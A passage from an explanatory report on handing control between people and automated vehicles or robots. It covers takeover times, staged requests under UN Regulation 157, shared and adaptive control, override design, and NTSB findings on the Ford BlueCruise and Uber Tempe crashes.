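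Neither the memory task nor the conversation had a clear effect on this duration, but the estimates are imprecise. For the pedestrian, the 95% confidence interval for the memory task's effect ran from about 2.4 seconds faster to 2.5 seconds slower, and a 2.5-second delay would matter to a driver who has five or seven seconds to take over. The tasks were spoken, so drivers could keep their eyes on the road.

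The study also shows that readiness is hard to infer from bodily signals. Azimi and colleagues counted fewer brief rises in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, during the memory task and the conversation than without a task. But the rate per minute did not differ significantly, so the lower counts may only reflect shorter recording periods. Drivers even reported less mental demand after takeovers that followed the memory task than after takeovers with no task. Any difference in readiness that these measurements may have captured did not show up in how long the drivers took to take back control.

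### Relearning the steering

Drivers may also have to readjust to how the car handles. The same turn of the wheel has a different effect at different speeds, and people learn to allow for this without thinking. Someone who stops driving at low speed and takes over at high speed may at first misjudge how the car will respond to steering, even if they fully understand the traffic.

Holly Russell, Lene Harbott and colleagues at Stanford University studied how 22 drivers took back control from a self-driving car on a track (*Motor learning affects car-to-driver handover in automated vehicles*, 2016). The drivers first practised a short course that included a lane change, and the car then drove itself for a while. Before some of the takeovers, the researchers changed how far the front wheels turned for a given movement of the steering wheel. Drivers then steered differently from before while they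 adjusted, even though they knew about the change and had a chance to try the new steering on a straight stretch. Drivers whose steering had not changed showed no comparable adjustment.

This experiment isolates the last step of a takeover better than the simulator studies do, because the drivers were alert and knew what was coming. They still could not steer as well as before until they had moved the wheel and seen the result, so an earlier warning would not have solved the problem unless it also gave them time to practise.

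Robot operators could have a similar difficulty. If an arm has picked up a heavy load while working by itself, it may respond more slowly to the joystick than it did when the operator last moved it. Telling the operator about the load would help them plan, but their first movements might still be too large or too small. This is an inference from driving, and how much it matters would depend on how much the robot's controller compensates for the load.

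### Takeovers without time pressure

A car may also hand over control for routine reasons, for example because it is approaching the driver's motorway exit. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied this kind of takeover, with no crash ahead, using 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper, and resumed control when the car prompted them.

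Drivers took significantly longer to take back control when they had been reading. Takeover times ranged from about 2 to about 26 seconds. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) reports that median takeover times are 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver was doing.

In a test without an emergency, a driver who takes a long time to take over may have been able to act sooner. It may be sensible to finish reading a paragraph and check the mirrors before taking the wheel. The short times from emergency experiments understate how long people need, because the drivers had to act before they were ready.

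Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in a meta-analysis (*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, 2019). Average takeover times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when the driver had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers who had been holding a device or doing a visual task took longer. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

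These findings help reconcile the individual experiments. Reading a newspaper occupies the eyes and hands, which the driver needs for the first steps of a takeover. A conversation leaves both free, so it may not delay the first response even if it affects understanding. But the meta-analysis covers only how soon people act, so a designer cannot use it to judge how well they drive afterwards.

### Planning for slow drivers

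If a car gives its driver only the average time to take back control, a large share of drivers will be too late. A designer therefore needs to know how long the slowest drivers take, and how slow a driver the car must allow for.

The seven-second group in the BMW simulator provides an example. Their first deliberate steering input came after 3.65 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds. Response times usually have a longer tail on the slow side, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but some people take very long. A lognormal distribution has this shape. For a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*, its parameters are:

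σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) ≈ 0.125, so σ ≈ 0.353

μ = ln(*m*) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.232

The time by which 95% of drivers have started to steer is then:

e^(μ + 1.645σ) ≈ 6.1 seconds

On this assumption, one driver in 20 would start steering with less than a second left before the crash, and about one in 45 would not have started when the seven seconds ran out. Around 43% would be slower than the average. A driver who starts steering late may already have braked, so these figures are not estimates of how many would crash.

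The slow end of the distribution is also what small experiments measure worst. With a normal distribution instead of a lognormal one, only about one driver in 170 would take more than seven seconds to start steering. A sample of 13 is too small to tell which distribution is right. Even if all 13 drivers act in time, the true share of late drivers could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one driver in 1,000 is late, a company would need to test about 3,000 drivers and find none late.

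Eriksson and Stanton criticise researchers and designers for relying on means and medians when planning transfers of control. The meta-analysis adds to this concern because conditions with long average takeover times also tend to have a wide spread. A task that slows the average driver by one second may slow the slowest drivers by considerably more. Adding one second to the warning would then protect typical drivers but not the slowest ones.

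### Did the volunteers expect the request?

People who volunteer for an experiment on automated driving can guess that the automation will hand over control at some point. Participants in the BMW experiment had also practised with the takeover request beforehand. Azimi and colleagues' participants each went through six takeovers, so they were inexperienced only for the first. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for months may be much less prepared.

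This objection deserves to be taken seriously. The meta-analysis found that people respond faster after a previous takeover. The BEA similarly notes that pilots in simulator training more or less know which failures to expect, so the exercises do not startle them as a real emergency would. Air France's co-pilots had passed such training and still did not recognise the problem when it appeared in an unfamiliar form.

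Other features of the experiments may make responses slower than they would be on a road. A simulator poses no physical danger, so participants may respond less urgently. Gold and colleagues told participants not to monitor the car and excluded four who had noticed the crash early, which probably made the remaining group slower than a mixture of real drivers. Real drivers may also expect a request to take over. A commuter whose car hands over control at the same exit every day will have had far more practice than any volunteer.

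The objection therefore matters most for rare and urgent takeovers. Simulator times are probably too optimistic for these, but nobody can calculate by how much from experiments in which everyone expects a request. A better test would have people use the automation for many uneventful hours before the first takeover and would count only that first response. It would need many participants because each would provide only one useful measurement. Researchers would also need to record what drivers understood and how steadily they drove afterwards, since a surprised person may take the controls just as fast as a prepared one and then do the wrong thing.

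## How can control pass smoothly between person and machine?

In a sudden takeover, a person has to find the controls, work out what is happening and steer within a few seconds. Designers have tried to make the handover less abrupt in four ways. A car can issue requests for help in stages and stop if nobody responds. In shared control, person and machine act on the same controls at the same time, so there may be no single moment of takeover. Adaptive automation changes the division of work as the operator's load or performance changes. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the robot can switch the level of autonomy.

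### Staged requests

A staged request gives the driver several chances to respond, each harder to miss than the last. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the timing for one kind of conditional automation, a system that keeps a car in its lane on motorway-like roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour.

| Time since the takeover request began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Stops films, games and other distractions on its built-in screens. Keeps driving. |
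| 4 seconds at the latest | Steps up the warning and includes a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and begins a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

During this manoeuvre, the car normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s². If a car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour keeps its speed for ten seconds after the request and then brakes at that rate, it covers 361 metres before braking and another 163 metres while braking, and stops after about 19 seconds in total. When the problem is predictable, for example because the driver's exit is coming up, the car must issue the request early enough that it can stop before reaching that point. In this example, that means at least 524 metres before the exit.

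The car cannot give as much notice of an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a lorry. It must issue the takeover request as soon as it detects the problem, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately.

This version of the regulation has applied since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, describes four supplements up to 2025, on matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. None of the descriptions mentions takeover timing. The regulation may cover fewer cars in future, because GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the UN's broader rules for automated driving, which date from June 2026.

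Ten seconds is longer than the five or seven that drivers had in the BMW simulator, but the slowest drivers may still respond too late, so the car must be able to stop itself if the driver does not take over in time.

The regulation also tries to prevent a driver from taking over by accident. Holding the wheel ends a request only if the car detects that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Otherwise the driver has to steer, or brake or accelerate while holding the wheel. Afterwards, the car may keep correcting the steering and gradually reduce its help, which might ease the readjustment that Russell, Harbott and colleagues observed on their test track. But a driver can pass these checks without understanding the situation, just as the Air France pilots held the controls and faced their instruments without understanding theirs.

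There is good reason for a takeover request to use several senses. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) reviews experiments in which drivers took over faster after urgent requests that combined sight, sound and vibration, and did worst with purely visual ones. Warnings that used more senses also annoyed people more, but the effect on perceived urgency was larger.

Pandey's own experiment used vibration to keep drivers informed before any takeover request. Participants played the game Fruit Ninja while a simulated Level 4 car drove through five road and traffic situations. Some felt vibration patterns that conveyed information about the road. They answered more questions about the situation correctly and looked up less often than participants without vibrations. They also played the game about as well as the others and did not find the vibrations disruptive. Pandey used vibration alone partly so that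 drivers would be less likely to mistake it for a takeover request, which usually uses signals to several senses.

The result is promising, but the experiment measured awareness rather than takeovers, so it does not show that people would take over better. Participants could also identify some situations simply by recognising the vibration pattern. Looking up less could be dangerous on a real road, because a driver who relies on vibrations will miss anything that has no pattern.

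A staged request depends on the car detecting that it needs to hand over. The regulation requires the car to recognise every such situation, but a car that has wrongly interpreted the road may not detect any problem. It then issues no request or warnings and does not stop. A driver who has been told to expect a warning has little reason to look up.

### Sharing the controls

In the simplest form of shared control, software blends two commands:

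*u* = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *m*

Here *h* is the person's command, *m* is the machine's command, and *a* is the human share, between 0 and 1. The result, *u*, goes to the motors. The person has full control when *a* is 1, and the machine has it when *a* is 0. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats an ordinary handover as a special case of blending in which *a* jumps between 0 and 1.

Suppose a box is lying in the road, and the car must steer at least 5 degrees left or right to miss it. The driver steers 10 degrees to the left, and the machine steers 6 degrees to the right. If left is positive and *a* is the driver's share of control, the blended steering angle is 10*a* − 6(1 − *a*), or 16*a* − 6.

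| Human share *a* | Steering command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° left | Misses the box |
| 0.75 | 6° left | Misses the box |
| 0.5 | 2° left | Hits the box |
| 0.25 | 2° right | Hits the box |
| 0 | 6° right | Misses the box |

Either the driver's plan or the machine's plan alone would have missed the box, but blending them causes a crash if the driver's share of the steering is between about 6% and 69%. A blended command always lies between the two original commands, so blending is safe at every share only if every command in between is safe. If the machine had steered 6 degrees to the left instead, the car would have missed the box at every share.

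Choosing how to divide control between the operator and the robot is the difficult part of shared control. The robot in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) gave equal weight to the operator's joypad and its own obstacle avoidance, a split the designers chose by rule of thumb. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) notes that the right split depends on the task, the user's skill and intentions, and how uncertain the robot is.

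Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa proposed this way of describing shared control in *A policy-blending formalism for shared control* (2013). In their experiments, people steered a robot arm towards an object while the robot predicted which object they wanted and helped them reach it. Dragan and Srinivasa compared timid with aggressive help and concluded that the robot's share of control should depend on the individual user and the context, including the robot's confidence in its prediction. Aggressive help can make a hard task easier when the prediction is right, but the user has to steer against the arm when it is wrong.

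A newer method, *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the share of control from moment to moment as a person corrects a robot arm that has learned its tasks from demonstrations. The human share rises when the person's command points in a different direction from the robot's, when the scene is unlike the robot's training data, or when the person pushes the controller harder. Under the paper's formula, if the robot is fully confident and its command points the same way as a gentle push (a fifth of full strength), the human share settles at about 9%. An equally gentle push in the opposite direction raises it to almost 100%. This would resolve the disagreement about the box in the driver's favour, but not at once. The software smooths the change so that the machine's share only halves at each step, and a car already close to the box might still hit it.

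The researchers compared this method with one in which the person takes full control during a correction. Blending made the transitions 57% smoother, as measured by how much the arm's command jumped when a correction began or ended. Both methods phased in the person's control gradually at the start, which makes the comparison fairer. In a study with 14 novices, blending also sped up the collection of corrections, but the researchers found no difference in participants' ratings of the experience. The smoother transitions therefore do not show that users felt more in control, and the study did not test whether they knew how much control they had.

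When software blends commands out of sight, users can only infer the machine's contribution from the result. In haptic shared control, the machine applies forces to the steering wheel or pedal, so the driver can feel what it is doing and either give way or push back. In the box example, the driver would feel the wheel resist and could overpower it.

David Abbink, Mark Mulder and Erwin Boer reviewed such systems in *Haptic shared control* (2012). They found ample evidence of short-term benefits, such as more accurate control, less effort and less need to look at the road. They found little evidence about long-term use, including whether drivers come to depend on the forces or lose their skills. This gap matters because designers hope haptic shared control will reduce out-of-the-loop problems, which may take months of use to develop.

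In one experiment that Pandey reviews, the accelerator pedal let drivers feel how close they were to the car in front. In the more critical situations, these drivers chose tracks on a CD player faster than drivers without this help, while keeping the same distance. In another experiment, forces on the steering wheel helped most when drivers could not see the road just ahead of the car. But steering forces can encourage people to drive faster, which may cancel some of the safety benefit.

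Haptic shared control could also fail when the machine is wrong and the driver gives way. Through the wheel, the driver can feel which way the machine is steering but not why, and after hundreds of helpful nudges may follow a bad one before checking the road. Weaker forces reduce this risk but also make the help less effective.

### Changing the division of work

Adaptive automation shifts whole tasks between person and machine. For example, an operator may drive a rescue robot while looking for survivors on its camera. When the work becomes too much, software takes over the driving and later hands it back. Designers can base the switch on a measure of the operator's load or performance, on an event such as a lost radio link, or on a schedule.

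Handing an automated task back to people from time to time can help them monitor it. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 study, where participants missed many automation failures. Participants supervised an automated engine task over three half-hour sessions while doing two other tasks by hand. One group had to do the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly got the task back. Both groups caught more failures once the task was automated again.

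Both ways of deciding when to return the task helped, so a designer may not need to measure each operator's performance to get this benefit. The result also supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. However, the improvement came within a single experiment, which does not show how often people would need such practice over months of work.

In David Kaber's dissertation, the level of automation had a larger effect on awareness than the share of time the automation was on. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*, found that the level mainly determined how well people did the main task, while the share of time mainly affected how heavy the workload felt and how well people monitored a gauge as a second task.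 They monitored the gauge better when the main task was automated for more of the time.

In the experiment, operators performed the main task best at low levels of automation and had the best awareness at intermediate levels. Combining the best level with the best share of time under automation did not produce the best results, so a designer cannot assume that their separate benefits will add up. The automation switched on a schedule rather than in response to each operator, so the experiment tests the effects of switching but not whether software can choose the right moment to switch.

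Choosing that moment is difficult because poor performance can have opposite causes. An operator who misses a fault may be overloaded and need the machine to take over a task, or may have drifted out of the loop and need a task back. Software that measures only missed faults can't distinguish these cases, and the wrong response would make the problem worse. Measurements of the body might help, but the recordings described earlier predicted people's awareness only weakly.

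Control can switch back and forth repeatedly even when the software measures the operator's load accurately. Suppose driving the robot adds 30 points to the load on a 100-point scale, bringing the total to 80. The software takes over the driving whenever the load is above 70, which reduces it to 50. Since 50 is below the limit, the software gives the driving back, the load returns to 80, and the cycle repeats while the operator is busiest. A designer can prevent this by setting a lower limit for giving the task back, such as 40. The operator then resumes driving only when the other work has eased enough for the total to stay below 70.

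### When either side can switch

An operator may disagree with software that decides when to switch control. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) examines this problem in robots meant for disaster response. Operators of such robots often have little training and work under great strain. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, for instance, workers in protective suits drove robots for hours after only brief instruction. They steered entirely by remote control because the organisations involved did not trust the robots' autonomous abilities.

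The robot in the researchers' earlier experiments had two levels of autonomy. The operator could drive it with a joypad, or click a location on a map and let the robot find its own way there. Operators who could switch between these levels did better in various circumstances than operators restricted to one. They switched when performance got worse or the situation called for it, but also because they preferred one level.

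Chiou and colleagues then added software that could also switch the level, based on a running measure of how well the robot was navigating. With a simulated robot, this mixed-initiative system led to better navigation than when only the operator could switch. Operators also did better on a second task, mentally rotating three-dimensional objects, and had a lower workload.

In the experiment with a real robot, the software had too little information about the context and sometimes competed with the operator for control. The first problem could lead to the second. An operator who slows down to look at a possible survivor may appear to be struggling because the robot is making little progress. If the software switches to autonomy and drives on, the operator has to switch back, and the software may then intervene again. A measure that works well in a simulated maze may therefore cause conflict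 in a search where speed is not the only goal.

Switching can also cause mode errors, even when the operator and the software choose the same mode. Suppose an operator sees the robot having trouble in a narrow passage and presses a button that toggles between manual control and autonomy. The software had already switched to autonomy half a second earlier, so the button returns the robot to manual control. The operator turns to another task, believing that the robot is driving itself. Separate buttons for the two modes would prevent this error, as they would on the wheelchair described earlier.

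Cars now have similar features. In September 2026, Tesla began releasing Automatic Collision Evasion, which can switch on the car's partial automation, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), while a person is driving by hand. According to Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla*, it can do so when a frontal collision is imminent and braking would not be enough. It can also do so when the driver is inattentive or seems to have switched off the automation by accident, and the automation continues driving afterwards.

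The same inputs have different effects during such a manoeuvre. The table compares the rules in the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's Model S manual with those reported in Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026).

| Driver's input | Ordinary supervised driving | Automatic Collision Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Switches the automation off | Slows the car more but does not end the manoeuvre |
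| Accelerator | Can urge a hesitant car on; the manual does not list it as a way to switch off | Has no effect |
| Steering wheel | Switches the automation off | Ends the manoeuvre only if the driver uses real force |

A sensible argument for the difference is that a startled driver may hit the brake by reflex, and ending an evasive manoeuvre halfway could leave the car pointing at the obstacle. But drivers who have learned that the brake gives them back control may expect to be steering when they are not. Software that restarts the automation after a seemingly accidental switch-off also relies on a guess about the driver's intent. If the driver switched it off on purpose, restarting it could lead to the same kind of conflict that Chiou and colleagues saw with their robot.

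### What should an override do?

Staged requests, shared control and mixed initiative all need a way for people to override the machine. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The street had a 30 mph speed limit and ended at a junction where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight on and was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

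*US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the driver told the sheriff's office a driver assistance system was engaged at the time. Tesla's head of self-driving replied that the driver had overridden it and was still pressing the accelerator after the crash. The two accounts may be compatible, because a driver can override part of an automatic system without switching it off. Regulation 157 defines an override as an input that takes priority while the system is still active. The NTSB's account does not specify which functions were still working in the Tesla.

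Fortune (2026) wrote that the finding suggested the software was not to blame. The finding indicates that the car's speed came from the driver pressing the pedal, but it does not explain why the driver pressed it or settle how a car should respond to such an input. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

A designer first has to decide how much of the automation an override should switch off. If pressing the accelerator affects only the speed, a driver can press it gently to move the car along when it hesitates at a junction, as Tesla's manual suggests, and leave the steering to the automation. But the driver may not understand this division of control, because the car may still be steering but no longer slowing down for obstacles. If any press switches off all the automation, the division is clear, but a driver whose hands are off the wheel suddenly has to steer.

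Regulation 157 offers a compromise for cars with conditional automation. Pressing the accelerator or brake beyond a set threshold immediately triggers a takeover request, but it switches the automation off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The car therefore keeps steering until the driver is ready to steer. For a strong or lasting press, this seems better than either extreme. The regulation does not cover partial automation such as Tesla's, but a manufacturer could still adopt the idea.

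A designer also has to decide which protections should stay on. Regulation 157 does not allow emergency braking to switch off along with the lane-keeping system, and it lets the car weaken or ignore a driver's input that is about to cause a collision. An older Tesla manual, *Collision Avoidance Assist*, describes a milder protection that reduces the motor's power when the driver presses hard on the accelerator with an obstacle ahead. In the manual's example, this reduces the force with which the car hits a garage door.

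Such protection can be dangerous. A driver may need full power to get off a railway crossing, and a false alarm could leave the car on the tracks. The car usually cannot distinguish a driver who is pressing the accelerator to escape danger from one who has mistaken it for the brake. Reducing power is therefore easier to justify than cutting it, especially when the sensors clearly detect a wall ahead. Investigators have not published what the car in Katy detected or whether any such protection acted, so it is unknown whether this would have helped there.

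Finally, the driver has to know what has changed. Tesla's manual describes a chime and an alert for when the automation disengages, but an override that leaves it engaged may not trigger them. Tessie's independent list of Tesla alerts includes one for the simpler cruise control, *APP_w356_driverOverriding*, with the message "Cruise control will not brake". From this the driver learns exactly which protection is missing, but according to the entry, the message appears after the driver has pressed the accelerator for at least ten seconds. A car accelerating at 4 m/s² goes from 30 to 70 miles an hour in about four and a half seconds, so the message would come too late for someone who has pressed the pedal to the floor.

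A warning could instead depend on how hard the driver presses the accelerator, with an immediate sound and a short message such as "You control the speed. The car will not brake." A driver who is panicking or convinced that their foot is on the brake may still not notice or understand it. Manufacturers could test the warning by having people override the automation in a simulator, then stopping the simulation and asking who is steering, who is controlling the speed, and whether the car would brake for an obstacle.

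## Can attention monitoring keep a supervisor ready?

Alerts about what a car is doing only help a driver who is paying attention. Many carmakers therefore install driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive and issue alerts when the driver seems not to be. Some early versions for partial automation only sensed whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel, which was a weak check of attention. Before a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla's partial automation was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. Many newer systems use a camera to estimate where the driver is looking.

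Two fatal crashes in 2024 showed that such a camera can miss a lot. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways as long as they watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) uses the cars' records to reconstruct where the drivers were looking.

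### The last five seconds in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 at about 75 mph, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane, on a straight, lit stretch of road where he could have seen it for about 12 seconds. Neither the man nor his car braked or steered, and the crash killed the Honda's driver.

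BlueCruise alerts a driver who looks away from the road for five continuous seconds. The timer resets when the camera detects even a 0.2-second look at the road. The table compares this timer, over the last five seconds before the crash, with a count that resets only after a two-second look at the road. Both start at zero when the recording begins.

| Where the driver looked | For how long | Ford's timer afterwards | Total time looking away |
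|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 1.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 3.0 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 s | 4.0 s |

The driver saw the road for one second in total, but Ford's timer never went above 1.6 seconds. The software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Under this rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance at the road for 0.2 seconds for a whole journey without an alert, watching the road only 4% of the time.

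People can spot a hazard in a very short look, but mainly when they expect one. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched brief clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, people needed less than half a second to detect most of them. When only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, they missed 57% of them, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. A driver on a quiet motorway at night is much closer to the one-in-a-hundred case.

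The driver also had to notice that the Honda was standing still, mainly from how fast it grew in his view. If his own car held a steady speed, the Honda would have grown by only about an eighth during his first look at the road and by a third during his second, which ended 1.2 seconds before the crash. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked away only briefly took 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. The first look was therefore probably his only real chance in those five seconds to notice the Honda in time.

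At 75 mph, the car was unlikely to make up for the driver's inattention by braking for a stopped vehicle. Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because Ford was worried that the car would brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warns that the system does not avoid crashes, but does not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to respond to a stationary car at that speed in the dark.

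The NTSB concluded that he had enough time to respond but didn't because the screen distracted him and he relied too much on the automation. The driver of a car ahead had seen the Honda and changed lanes. Investigators could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times Texas's legal limit.

### Would adding up glances have helped?

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has stricter criteria for driver monitoring. The car should alert the driver after a single three-second look away from the road, or when shorter looks away add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds. Only a two-second look back at the road resets the count.

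The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over this limit. That estimate is probably too high because it includes all of a look away that triggered an alert 29 seconds before the crash, and most of that look must have come before the 30-second period began. The records establish about ten seconds of looking away within that period.

The cumulative rule might therefore not have produced a useful warning. Ford's system issued a second alert eight seconds before the crash. The driver's total would have reached ten seconds at about the time of that alert if he had not looked at the road for two seconds in a row since the first one. If he had, the count would have restarted and might not have reached ten before the crash. The three-second limit for a single look away from the road would more clearly have helped, because it would have brought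 the second alert forward by at least two seconds.

But the driver did get an alert with eight seconds to go, when he could already have seen the Honda. He must have looked up, because the alert ended, but a few seconds later he was looking at the screen again. An earlier alert might have had the same result. Requiring a two-second look may matter more than adding up glances, because it gives the driver time to notice that a car ahead is getting closer. It still cannot make the driver think about what they see.

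Stricter rules may also produce more unnecessary alerts. Ford's software counts only looking through the windscreen as watching the road, so checking the side windows before changing lanes counts as looking away. If the software used a cumulative count, several of these checks could trigger a warning unless it could recognise them.

### A phone in front of the road

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E running BlueCruise hit a stopped car on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second one. The second car had apparently broken down, and the driver of the first had stopped to help. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

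The camera system recorded the Ford's driver as looking through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before the crash, and the software classed her as attentive with high confidence. But an image from the same camera, taken two seconds before the crash, showed her holding a dark object that resembled a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators tested whether the camera could mistake a look at a phone for a look at the road. They put a man in a stationary Mach-E, matched his posture to the picture, and noted how the software classified his gaze as he looked at a series of markers and at a phone he held on top of the wheel.

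| What the man looked at | How the software classed it |
|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Just below the windscreen, no phone | Instruments |
| Lower part of the windscreen, no phone | Windscreen |
| Phone on top of the wheel, upright or sideways | Windscreen |

The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze but not what the driver is looking at, so a driver looking at a phone held high enough to be in line with the road can appear to be watching the road.

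This test involved one person, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. It shows that the driver could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but not that she did. Investigators never got access to her phone, and the phone company's records show no call or text at the time of the crash. The NTSB considers phone use likely because of the picture and because she did not react to the cars ahead.

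The crash had several causes besides the automation. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. She was also travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. At the limit, she would have had a clear view of the stopped cars for almost eight seconds instead of about five. A car ahead of her had just swerved around them and may have hidden them for part of that time.

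Even a camera that recognised the phone might not have prevented this crash, because a drunk driver can look at the road and still react too late. Ford's camera does not check for drowsiness or impairment. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it does not work while BlueCruise is steering.

The car also made it easy to speed. BlueCruise can run without the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the limit, and this feature was apparently off. Even with it on, the driver could have set the car to 65 mph in the work zone, because Ford allows up to 20 mph above the limit.

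### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB recommended that Ford improve the monitoring in its new cars. The system should add up short distractions over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. The NTSB also recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and allow less speeding.

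The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. It also wants these cars to record what the automation was doing before a crash and to notify the manufacturer of the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. If manufacturers miss fatal crashes like these, we cannot tell from crash counts how often driver monitoring fails.

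In letters of 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation to reply within 90 days. Ford first responded, in a statement quoted by ArcaMax, that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that Ford would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". It also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". This is misleading about the San Antonio crash, where the drunk driver was in the stopped car and police found no signs that the Ford's driver was intoxicated.

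Ford is right that nothing had broken, since it had designed the timer to restart after each glance. But a system can work as designed and still be inadequate for the person who depends on it, a point that also arises in the dispute about the Halden experiment.

NHTSA had opened its own investigation in April 2024. It later upgraded this to an engineering analysis of 129,222 vehicles, which must precede any recall decision, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. One aim, quoted in Teslarati's *NHTSA dives deeper into Ford BlueCruise investigation*, was to evaluate whether drivers can respond to situations that exceed the system's limits. In June 2025, NHTSA asked Ford for more information and said it knew of four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones (NHTSA, 2025). It does not appear to have announced an outcome.

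More people are using BlueCruise. According to *‘The price is really the point’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Ford says its customers have driven more than a billion miles hands-free, and it plans to fit the hardware for a second generation of BlueCruise to every one of its cheapest electric pickups from 2027. A change to the monitoring would therefore affect many more drivers than Mach-E owners alone.

### When watching is the job

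The drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia were members of the public on private journeys, but a trained person who is paid to watch may do no better. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The woman in the driver's seat was there to supervise the car and take over when necessary.

In its 2019 report on the crash, the NTSB found that the operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. She looked back at the road about a second before the impact, too late to avoid it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause, but it also found serious faults in the software and the company.

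The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classed her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it withheld braking for a second, a delay that Uber had added to prevent unnecessary braking. The operator got an audible alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

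Uber had also made the supervisor's job harder by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera recorded the operators and could have revealed phone use, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency and attributed the company's poor oversight to an inadequate safety culture. Its list of contributing factors also included Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona.

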